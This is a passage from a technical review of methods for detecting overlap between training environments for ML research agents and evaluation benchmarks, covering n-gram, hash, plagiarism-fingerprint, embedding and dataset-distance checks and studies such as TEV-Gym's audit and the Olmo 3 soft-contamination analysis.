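| Data and files | File hashes, or row hashes for tables | Resizing, re-encoding, rounding |
| Tools and harness | Hashes and fingerprints of scripts; Jaccard on lists of commands | New names for the same commands |
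| Grader | Fingerprints and syntax trees for code; n-grams for rubrics | Rewriting the grader with another library |
| Solutions, if available | Fingerprints and syntax trees | A different method for the same problem |

None of these measures detects a shared genre. In practice, developers mostly compare only the instructions. *Tmax* (2026), *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) and *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which all describe tasks for training agents in a terminal, do so. If a developer reports that no environment overlaps with a benchmark, this usually means that no passage of the instructions overlaps.

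### TEV-Gym's check and its calibration

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more informative published checks for overlap. Its training set, TEV-Gym, has 1,170 environments in seven areas of computing and mathematics. A generator program builds each environment by creating a small fictional world, such as a retailer's customers and sales, and then damaging some of the files that describe it. The agent has to repair the damage or work out a result, and the grader compares the agent's output with the hidden original.

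The team tested its trained models on ALE-CM, a set of 18 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, and on three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a terminal. To look for leaks, it compared the instructions of all 1,170 environments with the text of the evaluation tasks, after converting both to lowercase and keeping only letters and digits. No environment shared a 13-gram or an 8-gram with any evaluation task. The only matches were 5-grams, such as "not modify files under input".

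A count of zero can also mean that the program doesn't work. Hu and colleagues ruled this out by finding 156 shared 13-grams when they compared the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with those of versions 3.0 and 4.0 in the same way.

They also calculated each evaluation task's nearest-neighbor similarity, which is its highest single-word Jaccard index with any training environment. To help interpret these values, they compared tasks with other tasks from the same benchmark. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 rows below cover the computing and mathematics tasks on which the team tested its models.

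| Evaluation tasks | Compared with | Tasks sharing a 13-gram | Tasks sharing an 8-gram | Nearest-neighbor Jaccard: median | Nearest-neighbor Jaccard: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-CM (18) | TEV-Gym | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| ALE-CM (18) | Other ALE-CM tasks | 2 | 13 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22) | TEV-Gym | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22) | Other Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks | 22 | 22 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
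| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18) | TEV-Gym | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18) | Other Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks | 18 | 18 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | TEV-Gym | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The wording comparison is reassuring for Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are much closer to one another than to anything in TEV-Gym. The 13-gram counts exaggerate this contrast because all the Terminal-Bench tasks end with the same instruction. Filtering out boilerplate first, as MixtureVitae's developers did, would probably have left fewer of those tasks matching.

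The median vocabulary similarity between ALE-CM tasks and TEV-Gym environments is 0.22, lower than the median of 0.28 between pairs of ALE-CM tasks. The main text of the paper reports only the medians. But the highest similarity is 0.38 between an ALE-CM task and a TEV-Gym environment, and 0.34 between two ALE-CM tasks. So at least one ALE-CM task is closer in vocabulary to a training environment than any two ALE-CM tasks are to each other.

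The comparison isn't quite fair, since each task had 1,170 possible matches in TEV-Gym and only 17 within ALE-CM, and a larger pool tends to give a higher maximum. But pool size can't be the whole explanation, because the Terminal-Bench tasks were compared with the same 1,170 environments and never scored above 0.18.

A more likely reason is that Hu and colleagues designed the generators to cover ALE-CM's seven subdomains. They drew partly on the benchmark's released task specifications to describe what each subdomain includes, and they acknowledge that part of the training mix "is built against the interfaces of ALE-CM". The resemblance is visible in the titles. ALE-CM has tasks called "AWS Cost Optimization Analysis", "Retail ETL Warehouse Cleanup" and "Checkpoint Consolidation V2". TEV-Gym's pipeline produced environments called "AWS cost optimization analysis" and "Retail Warehouse ETL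 Recovery", as well as one on consolidating checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. (ETL is the work of extracting, transforming and loading data.)

These pairs clearly share a genre and may share a template. Even if they do share a template, the check could find no overlap, because the developers wrote new instructions and generated new data. Zero shared n-grams shows that nobody copied passages of the instructions, but it doesn't show whether practice on one task prepares an agent for the other. To find out whether the AWS tasks share a template, someone would have to read both or compare their graders.

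The published scores provide no evidence that the three namesakes accounted for the improvement after training. With five attempts per task, the 27-billion-parameter model fully solved about three of the 18 ALE-CM tasks before training and five afterwards. Both new successes were in the mathematics and science category, which includes none of the namesakes.

Hu and colleagues' second argument is that no environment has exactly the same folder of input files as any evaluation task. They call this structural cleanliness, since every environment comes from a freshly generated world. This is weak evidence because a single changed value makes two folders differ, so even an environment that copied an evaluation task with a new random seed would pass this test.

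When the team added a generator to TEV-Gym, it compared the new generator's code, specification and data with those of all existing generators and rejected near-duplicates. It could in principle have checked the evaluation tasks more thoroughly by running the same comparison against them, at least where their code and data are public. This would be especially useful for anyone who wants to test a TEV-trained model on MLE-bench, because the pool of specifications that inspired the generators included 82 MLE-bench competitions. MLE-bench has the same number in total, with 75 test competitions and seven development ones.

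### The plagiarism check in MLE-bench

Solutions to old Kaggle competitions are easy to find online, so an agent could win a medal by reproducing one. To detect this, Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a code-fingerprinting tool, to compare each agent's code with the competition's top 50 public notebooks, which combine code with notes and results. Dolos replaced variable and function names, took fingerprints from runs of 23 tokens, and calculated the fraction of fingerprints that the two files shared. Under the rules, an attempt that scores above 60% with any notebook is disqualified and flagged for human review. No medal-winning submission scored above 60%.

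A later experiment suggests that 60% is a lenient cut-off. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) applies Dolos to 30 MLE-bench tasks and 1,350 human solutions. For pairs of human solutions, the median containment was 0.008 and the 99th percentile was 0.453. For pairs of a human solution and one from Malena, the system under test, the 99th percentile was 0.020. If these scores are comparable with those of Chan and colleagues, an agent could copy more than a third of a notebook, far more than most human solutions have in common, and stay below the cut-off. But the human pairs apparently include solutions to different competitions, which lowers the percentiles, so pairs from the same competition would be a better basis for comparison.

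Even a stricter cut-off would detect only copied code. Chan and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell when an agent reuses a winner's high-level strategy.

Dolos began as a tool for finding plagiarism among students, but people have since used it to compare copyrighted code with code from language models, according to *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024). It works on any two collections of source files, so a developer could also use it on environments.

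The simplest adaptation would compare the graders and data-preparation scripts of each training environment with those of each evaluation task. The developer should first remove code that occurs in nearly every environment, or shared packaging would dominate the score. Short graders are also a problem, because a grader with only a few lines that call a standard AUC function has hardly any fingerprints and matches every other AUC grader.

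Comparing solutions would reveal more. A developer could have one agent solve both the training environment and the evaluation task several times, then run Dolos on the resulting scripts. To interpret the scores, the developer would need an upper baseline from separate attempts at the same evaluation task and a lower one from scripts for an unrelated task. The lower baseline is probably well above zero, because an agent tends to write its imports and training loops similarly each time. If the scripts for the environment and the evaluation task are as similar as those from two attempts at the evaluation task, the environment is probably a near-duplicate. This method would expose environment A regardless of how its developer had worded the instructions or encoded the images. It takes several full runs per task, so it makes sense only for pairs that already look suspicious.

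### Filters in developers' own reports

Large developers discuss decontamination in their model documentation. For example, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each have a section on it. Several openly described projects publish their exact rules, which vary a good deal.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter for data used in midtraining, a late stage of training on text that comes before reinforcement learning. The developers focused on this stage because earlier research had found that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. They removed matches with every split of every benchmark in their test suite, including training splits, because they also used some of those for evaluation. The first version of the filter failed on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing error, and it also mishandled a benchmark whose items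 are short questions about a passage. Reporting only the number of matches wouldn't reveal such errors, but controls like the one in TEV-Gym's check are a simple way to catch them.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is more directly relevant because it gives the filter settings for reinforcement-learning data as well as for training on example answers. For reinforcement-learning data, the filter compares prompts with benchmark questions. Its verbatim score is the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in the prompt. If this score reaches 0.5, or a separate score for similarity of meaning reaches 0.75, a language model judges the pair. The developers remove the training item if the judge rates the contamination at severity 3 or higher.

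*daVinci-Prover* (2026) applies a narrower rule to theorems in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The filter deletes comments and proofs, hides the theorem's name, and looks for an exact match of what remains. A match counts automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short statements can easily match by chance.

| Source | Text compared | Rule | Reported result |
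|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Midtraining documents | Sample n-grams at regular intervals and remove matches | First version failed on some benchmarks |
| *Tmax* | Task descriptions | Flag a task that shares one 13-gram | No overlap in its own set; at most 0.5% in one other set |
| *LiteCoder-Terminal* | Task instructions | Remove tasks that overlap with the benchmark's 13-grams | 11,255 recorded runs in the filtered set |
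| *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* | Task descriptions | Search for identical texts and 13- or 14-token runs, then review the closest pairs for meaning | No matches; 190 pairs reviewed and all 1,535 tasks kept |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Prompts | Send to a judge at 0.5 verbatim or 0.75 semantic overlap; remove at severity 3 | – |
| *daVinci-Prover* | Theorem statements | Exact match after hiding names, with a minimum length | 29 of 2,137 evaluation problems found in the training data |

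Filters with the same n can differ greatly in strictness. A 60-word benchmark question, for example, has 48 13-grams. Tmax's rule flags a training task that shares one of them. On 13-grams alone, a verbatim score of 0.5 would require 24 shared 13-grams, which takes an unbroken copied passage of 36 words. Tmax's lower threshold catches more real copies, but it also flags tasks that share only a standard closing line.

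The low counts for terminal tasks are unsurprising, because instructions that a language model or a generator wrote from scratch rarely share long passages with a benchmark by chance. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* reports a highest Jaccard index of 0.006 on 5-grams, which would rule out extensive copying but not a semantic duplicate. Mathematics problems, by contrast, circulate widely in the same words, which may be why daVinci-Prover's developers found some matches even with an exact-match rule.

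Developers seldom test whether their filters remove the right items. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, audited eight removal rules on 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, totalling about 1.67 million items. Xin checked the rules against 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems, which two people had labelled independently. The two reviewers disagreed on about one pair in ten before settling their differences. Reviewers would probably disagree more often about ML environments than about mathematics problems, which are short and have definite answers, because two environments can share data but have different graders.

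### The four environments under these measures

Suppose a developer uses the usual check, searching the instructions of all four environments for E's 13-grams. The search flags C, the leaf disease contest, because C and E share packaging and so probably start with the same general rules about where to save the submission and how to check its format, much as all MLE-bench tasks do. It doesn't flag A, because the developer reworded A's instructions. Whether it flags B depends on how closely B's author followed E's phrasing. D shares at most a stock phrase with E about leaving the input files alone. A filter that removed every flagged environment would remove C, which has its own photographs, and keep the environment that has E's images.

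Hashing the images corrects this, as long as A's developer left the files unchanged. If the developer resized them, the hashes won't match either, leaving only the grader and the solutions as evidence. C needs the opposite correction. Once the developer removes the shared rules and the format checker from the comparison, little is left to match except perhaps the metric.

B remains the hardest to judge. Its images match nothing in E, and its AUC grader matches that of any other AUC task. Comparing solutions would detect the outline that scripts for B and E share, but a script for classifying cats and dogs would share much of it too.

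## Embedding distance between tasks and between datasets

Environment A got the lowest possible word-overlap score because its instructions share no words with those of task E. Embeddings can detect similar meaning in such texts. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, such as "cancer" and "tumor".

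### From text to a score

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors u and v, it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

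Suppose a toy model describes each task with three numbers, one each for medicine, image classification and roads. E gets (4, 3, 0), A gets (3, 4, 0) and B gets (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine of E and A is (12 + 12 + 0)/25, or 0.96, while that of E and B is 9/25, or 0.36. Word overlap gave the opposite order. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and no single entry has a plain meaning like "roads".

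Cosine similarity can be computed on any vectors, including word counts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* reports a highest cosine of 0.083 between training and benchmark tasks, but it uses TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight. Two texts that share no words score 0 even if they mean the same thing, so a low TF-IDF cosine adds little to an n-gram search.

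To check a training set, a developer embeds every environment once and stores the vectors, then embeds an evaluation task and ranks the environments by their cosine similarity to it. The highest score is the task's nearest-neighbor similarity, and the top-ranked environments are the ones to read first. For 1,000 environments and 75 tasks, a laptop can compute all 75,000 cosines in about a second once the vectors exist.

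Averaging over all the environments could hide a near-copy of E, which is what the developer is looking for. If one environment has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with E and the other 999 have 0.2, the average is 0.201. That is a fair description of the training set as a whole, but it doesn't reveal the near-copy.

### Choosing what to embed

An environment is a folder of different kinds of files, so someone has to choose what to give the embedding model. That choice can change which environment ranks as most similar to an evaluation task.

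Most checks, like that of Hu and colleagues, use only the instructions. The general rules that C and E share would raise the cosine of their instructions too. When instructions are long, one vector represents the whole text, so a single sentence about the origin of the data may barely affect it. Splitting the text into chunks helps. The reinforcement-learning filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* embeds prompts in chunks and applies its cut-off of 0.75 to the highest cosine between any two chunks. But one shared paragraph of boilerplate is then enough to produce a high score.

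*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), which studies agents that look up their own past tasks, embeds the instruction together with the start of the agent's first observation. This helps distinguish tasks that have the same goal but start from different states. For an ML task, the first observation could be a list of files and the first few rows of data.

Embedding the grader code would distinguish a task scored by AUC from one scored with a rubric, but it wouldn't distinguish E from other tasks scored by AUC. For image datasets, a developer needs an image-embedding model and a way to combine thousands of vectors into one comparison.

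A language model can also summarize each environment, and the summaries can then be embedded. The result depends largely on the summarizing prompt. SandMLE's prompt, which leaves out the story, would put B next to E. A prompt that asks where the data came from and what it depicts would put A next to E and B far away. Both summaries are accurate, but they describe different layers. A developer who publishes a single cosine has chosen one layer, perhaps without noticing. Embedding each layer separately and publishing several values would be better.

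Two embedding models can also give the same pair different cosine similarities, so a cut-off of 0.75 in one project may not be equivalent to 0.75 in another. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), which traces how developers use one model to build another, reports that Nemotron's developers used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to remove training examples too close to four coding benchmarks. It points out that the embedding model then determines which data stays.

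### Embedding what the agent does

Two environments can have different instructions and files but require much the same work. To detect this, a developer could run one agent in both and compare its trajectories, which are the records of its actions and their results. Several papers from 2026 embed trajectories, but for other purposes, such as predicting whether a run will succeed or choosing a cheaper set of tests.

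*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) joins each action and its result into one text and embeds it as a vector of 768 numbers. The average of a run's vectors does not depend on the order of the steps, so an agent that holds out validation data before training its model would get the same average as one that does so afterwards, when it is too late to help. The paper therefore also uses the variation between steps and the vectors from the start, middle and end of the run. *Divergent Paths* (2026) keeps the whole sequence of embedded actions and observations and trains a second network on it.

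Other methods shorten the record first. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), a language model summarizes each run as the goal, the context the agent explored, its edits and an overview of its path. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from 12 structural features instead of a text embedding. These include how much the agent edits and tests, how often errors occur and how often the agent repeats itself.

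These methods could disagree about D and E. In both, an agent inspects some files, writes a script and fixes its errors, so the 12 features might be similar, but the text of the steps would be about sales dates in one and tissue images in the other.

A trajectory also depends on which agent produced it. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) trains simple classifiers to test whether its embeddings encode five attributes, three of which concern the system rather than the task. A comparison of two environments should therefore use the same agent and harness in both, with several runs in each.

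### The search of Olmo 3's training data

The best evidence on what a given cosine similarity means comes from *Soft Contamination* (Spiesberger et al., February 2026, later revised). Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3 because its developers release the training data. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining and midtraining text and all the data from three later stages (about 2 million worked examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts), then looked for close matches to four benchmarks. These were MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (programming-contest problems), MuSR (murder mysteries that require multi-step reasoning) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

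The training texts closest to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, and the researchers found no duplicates among them. In the reinforcement-learning data, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they think the copies probably caused the rise. This is plausible, but they did no comparison run without the copies. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so general improvement could explain part of the later gain.

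Semantic duplicates are hard to recognize automatically, so for MBPP and CodeForces the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label pairs with high cosine similarity. It found semantic duplicates for every MBPP test item and for 78% of CodeForces problems. The single nearest neighbor was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems, but the share rose to 77.5% when the search covered the 100 nearest. A developer who reads only the top match for each task would therefore miss most of the problems that have duplicates.

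Across 128,408 pairs of training and benchmark texts, the share of duplicates rose with the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It was under 1% below 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85% above 0.8, though few pairs scored that high and the margins of error there were wide. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6. This is likely to produce many false matches, since even above 0.8, 15 to 40% of pairs were not duplicates. The values apply only to the embedding model they used and to short texts about code.

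All of these shares depend on the judge. To test it, the researchers hand-labeled 23 CodeForces pairs in each category and up to 20 MBPP pairs, then ran the judge ten times on each pair.

| True relation of the pair | Counts as a duplicate? | Judge's errors on CodeForces | Judge's errors on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem in different words | Yes | 0% | 3.5% |
| Benchmark problem is a special case of the training problem | Yes | 30.4% | 16.5% |
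| Training problem solves only part of the benchmark problem | No | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Unrelated | No | 0% | 4.5% |

The researchers conclude that these errors make duplicates look rarer than they are. That seems right for CodeForces. For MBPP, it depends on how many candidate pairs are unrelated, because with enough of them, the 4.5% wrongly judged to be duplicates would outnumber the duplicates that the judge missed.

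The definition of a duplicate raises a more serious question. Under the judge's final prompt, a pair counts if the training problem "provides significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the benchmark problem. This is looser than requiring that someone who has learned to solve one can solve the other. Among 2,350 confirmed pairs sorted by type, the largest group shared an algorithm but had different problem statements (63.2% of CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of MBPP pairs). Only 9.9% of CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of MBPP pairs were rewordings in the same language, and another 15.3% and 2.2%, respectively, were nearly word for word.

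For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If every 0 becomes +1 and every 1 becomes −1, a program for the second problem also solves the first. But a programmer still has to think of that conversion, and a textbook might present the two problems as an example and an exercise. A reader who counts only rewordings as contamination would get a figure well below 78% for CodeForces.

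Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt filters based on wording, since no standard filter it compared removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also surveyed the documentation of nine model releases and found that every decontamination method named there works on wording, while the one mention of a semantic method gives no details. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a more recent release, searched for shared 8-grams and acknowledges that this won't find paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger and colleagues also generated duplicates themselves, and on these, cosine similarity usually separated true pairs from others better than n-grams or shared words did.

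However, they propose filtering with a classifier rather than relying on a cosine cut-off. They trained two smaller models as classifiers on the judge's labels. On held-out pairs, the classifiers found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates according to the judge. The classifiers may also have learned the judge's broad definition of a duplicate.

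### Training on duplicates and on close neighbors

To measure how much duplicates in the training data affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning in the training answers. They paired each benchmark with a control benchmark that tests a similar skill with different tasks. In another condition, they trained the model on texts from Olmo 3's own training data that had high cosine similarity to the benchmark but weren't duplicates.

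| Benchmark and control | Training data | Accuracy, half with copies in training | Accuracy, other half | Accuracy, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR; True Detective | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Same logic, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| | Close non-duplicates (two sets) | – | 68.6%, 65.3% | 25.1%, 26.7% |
| ZebraLogic; ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
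| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP; HumanEval | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Rewritten Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Standard errors range from 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

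On MuSR, new stories built on the same logic helped as much as exact copies. The gain was as large on the half that the model hadn't trained on, so memorizing individual answers can't explain it. The model apparently learned how to solve this type of generated mystery, and it may have learned much of that from its teacher. It reached about 87% after training on exact copies with answers from Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, and 82.5% with answers from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

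The researchers call this shallow generalization: the skill carries over within the benchmark but not beyond it. The evidence that it does not carry further is weaker, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, which may be too hard to show a real improvement. The half of MuSR that the practice material did not target is a useful comparison for ML environments. Its mysteries have different characters and clues from the practice material, but they share the same template because the same generator produced them. A filter that removed every near-copy of those mysteries would have left the whole gain in place.

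The ZebraLogic results show that duplicates don't always help. Rewording the puzzles produced almost no gain, and combining rewording with shuffled clues and swapped categories lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the growing distance between the altered puzzles and the real ones. The results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

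MBPP is the exception to shallow generalization. Training on rewritten solutions raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The model seems to have improved at Python in general. The rewritten solutions had an explanatory comment above each line, which may have taught the model to reason as it writes, although this is a guess. A developer who knew only that the training data contained semantic duplicates of MBPP would have wrongly dismissed this improvement as contamination.

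The condition with close non-duplicates most directly tests whether a high cosine similarity is enough to make a text useful practice. After training on these texts, the changes on MuSR and MBPP were within the margin of error, and the ZebraLogic score fell by 14 percentage points. So ranking high in a nearest-neighbor list isn't evidence that training on an item will raise a score.

This test doesn't rule out gains from closer, well-made material. For MuSR, the closest texts available had cosines of around 0.40, which is not close by the study's own curve. For ZebraLogic, the closest texts were mostly puzzles of the same kind from the web, and the size of the fall suggests that something in their format or answers interfered with what the model already knew.

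In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, so they trained on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and compared this with training on 10,000 clean examples.

| Model after ten passes through the data | Gain over clean training, mysteries with duplicates | Gain over clean training, other mysteries |
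|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All these gains are statistically significant. However, part of Olmo's gain comes from a decline in the clean run, and after five passes Olmo showed no gain on the other mysteries. The dose is also less natural than it sounds, because the rate comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are probably among the easiest to duplicate by accident. Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. And because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set.

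A more basic limit for research on ML research agents is that the study trained models to imitate worked answers to short problems. The researchers state that their search doesn't cover reinforcement-learning environments. There, the agent has no answer to imitate, works for hours and learns from a reward. A near-copy of a test task might help the agent less, because it has to discover the solution first, or more, because it can try the task hundreds of times.

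### Earlier evidence on similarity and scores

The poor result for close non-duplicates fits an older finding. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common assumption that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. They measured similarity by word frequencies, by embeddings and by how well a language model could predict the text, then compared the results with three models' scores on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of short tasks. None of the 30 correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The strongest involved word-pair frequencies, not embeddings.

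The measures also did not correlate with one another. Tasks that ranked high by embedding similarity did not tend to rank high by word frequency, so which tasks counted as "similar to the training data" depended on the measure, even for short texts.

Similarity did predict scores when the task stayed the same. Yauney and colleagues translated forum posts from English into other languages, and accuracy fell as the share of translated text grew. But in another test they kept the posts and changed the question. A model that could tell bicycle forum posts from computer science forum posts did no better than chance at telling whether a post was written before or after noon. The texts, and so their similarity to the training data, were practically the same in both cases.

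*LMD3* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that the right similarity measure can explain a significant part of performance. Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the idea, since they tested models of at most 7 billion parameters and all the tasks may have been about equally similar to such large training sets. Their forum experiment still shows why an embedding of the data files alone can mislead. For example, if a task used E's images but required identifying the scanner that took each one, the images would match perfectly even though the answers to E would be of no use.

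### Distances between labeled datasets

Two methods from transfer learning research address this problem by comparing the labels as well as the data. Both apply to the data layer.

Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, represent a classification task by which parts of a neural network matter for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one network that has already learned to recognize everyday objects, called the probe network, and use it for every task.
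2. Retrain only its last layer to predict the new task's labels.
3. Estimate how much the predictions would change if each of the other weights changed slightly. This quantity is called the Fisher information.
4. Average the result over the weights in each filter (a unit that detects one visual pattern), which leaves one number per filter.

The Fisher information matrix is

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\,\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

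where x is an image, y a label drawn from the network's own predictions and w the weights. Task2Vec uses only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. To compare tasks a and b, it divides each entry of both vectors by the sum of the two and takes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. Suppose the network has two filters, and the tasks have vectors (9, 1) and (1, 9). After the division these become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with a cosine of 0.18/0.82, or 0.22, and a distance of 0.78. Two tasks that rely on the filters equally have a distance of 0.

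In a collection of clothing photos, Achille and colleagues found that the tasks of recognizing jeans, denim and ripped clothes had similar vectors. Average image features couldn't separate the clothing tasks sensibly, because all the tasks used photos from the same domain. Achille and colleagues also propose an asymmetric distance that favors complex source tasks, since training on a hard, general task often helps more than training on an easy one that is closer to the target.

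Task2Vec needs a loss function (a formula for how wrong a prediction is), a probe network suited to the type of data, and enough labeled examples, because with very few the vector falls back to a default value. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tests an estimate that takes less compute by reusing numbers from ordinary training. Both this version and the original did better than picking the largest dataset when used to choose which dataset a model should train on before a target task.

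Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, avoid the probe network. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one pile of sand into the shape of another with the least effort. Here the grains are labeled examples, and the cost of moving one example onto another is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\big(d(x,x')^p+W_p^p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\big)^{1/p}$$

The first term is the distance between the images. The second is the distance between their labels, where α_y is the set of images with label y and W_p is an optimal-transport distance between two such sets. The label names are not used, so "cancer" and "damage" can be compared as long as their images can. The distance between the datasets is the average distance between matched examples, under the matching that minimizes this average.

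Two datasets can contain the same four images, with brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, but label them differently. In this example, the first dataset labels images 1 and 2 "healthy" and images 3 and 4 "cancer". The second labels each image by its scanner, with 1 and 3 from scanner A and 2 and 4 from scanner B. A comparison without labels gives a distance of 0 because every image has an identical partner. With labels and p = 1, "healthy" is 0.5 from scanner A and 1.5 from scanner B, while "cancer" is 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B. The best matching then has an average distance of 1 per image, so the method distinguishes the two tasks.

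The method needs labeled examples and a distance between them, but no training. Text must first be converted to embeddings by a model. Exact label distances are very slow to compute for large groups of images, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi approximate each group by its average and spread. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the calculation further.

In Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's experiments, training on one dataset before another tended to help more when the distance between them was smaller. The handwritten digits of MNIST were closer to a set of handwritten letters than to another set of digits, and training on the letters first helped most. Similarity was a better predictor here than in the study by Yauney and colleagues. One likely reason is that these experiments kept the model and the type of task fixed and changed only the data, much like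 the translation test in which similarity did predict scores.

ML research environments vary in many more ways than these methods measure. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left out the loss function and the type of model, and neither method accounts for the instructions, the tools or the time limit. Both methods are also hard to apply across different kinds of data. There is no natural distance between a tissue image and a row in a table of house prices, and no single probe network handles both. Within MLE-bench, a developer could use these methods to compare image tasks with each other, but not to rank a mixed collection.

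Both methods estimate how well an image classifier trained on one dataset would do on another. The learner in environment A is instead an agent that writes the program to train such a classifier, and it can reuse that program on images that look nothing like the original ones.

### Where A to D would probably fall

A would be close to E by nearly every measure here. Their instructions should have similar embeddings because the tumor sentence is a paraphrase, and both dataset distances should be near zero because the images and labels come from the same source. These distances would stay fairly small even if A's developer had resized the images slightly, whereas file hashes would no longer match. D's instructions would be far from E's, and neither dataset distance applies to D because repairing a table isn't a classification task.

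C's rank depends on how the text is prepared. If the shared rules are left in, C's instructions could rank above A's. If they are removed, the text would show that C is another image contest on a different subject. C's leaf photographs would probably be some distance from the tissue patches.

B could be at almost any distance from E, depending on what is embedded. The instructions would probably have a moderate cosine similarity, since the request is the same but the subject is different. With summaries that leave out the subject matter, B would be nearly identical to E and closer to it than C is. With the images, B would be far from E, and Task2Vec might give no usable answer for a set of only 150 images.

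If the instructions scored between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale like that of Spiesberger and colleagues, B would fall where the share of duplicates changes fastest, so a small change in wording or embedding model could move it across a cut-off. Checking B by hand wouldn't settle the matter either, because researchers use different standards. Many problems in the mathematics collections that Xin audited came from recurring templates, with the same scenario and new numbers or names. Xin doesn't count such variants as contamination, and found that they made up much of what a lenient similarity cut-off removes. Spiesberger and colleagues count two problems as duplicates if the same algorithm solves both. B has E's template with a new subject and new data, so it would probably be harmless by Xin's standard but could be a duplicate by theirs.

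## Ratings by experts and by language models

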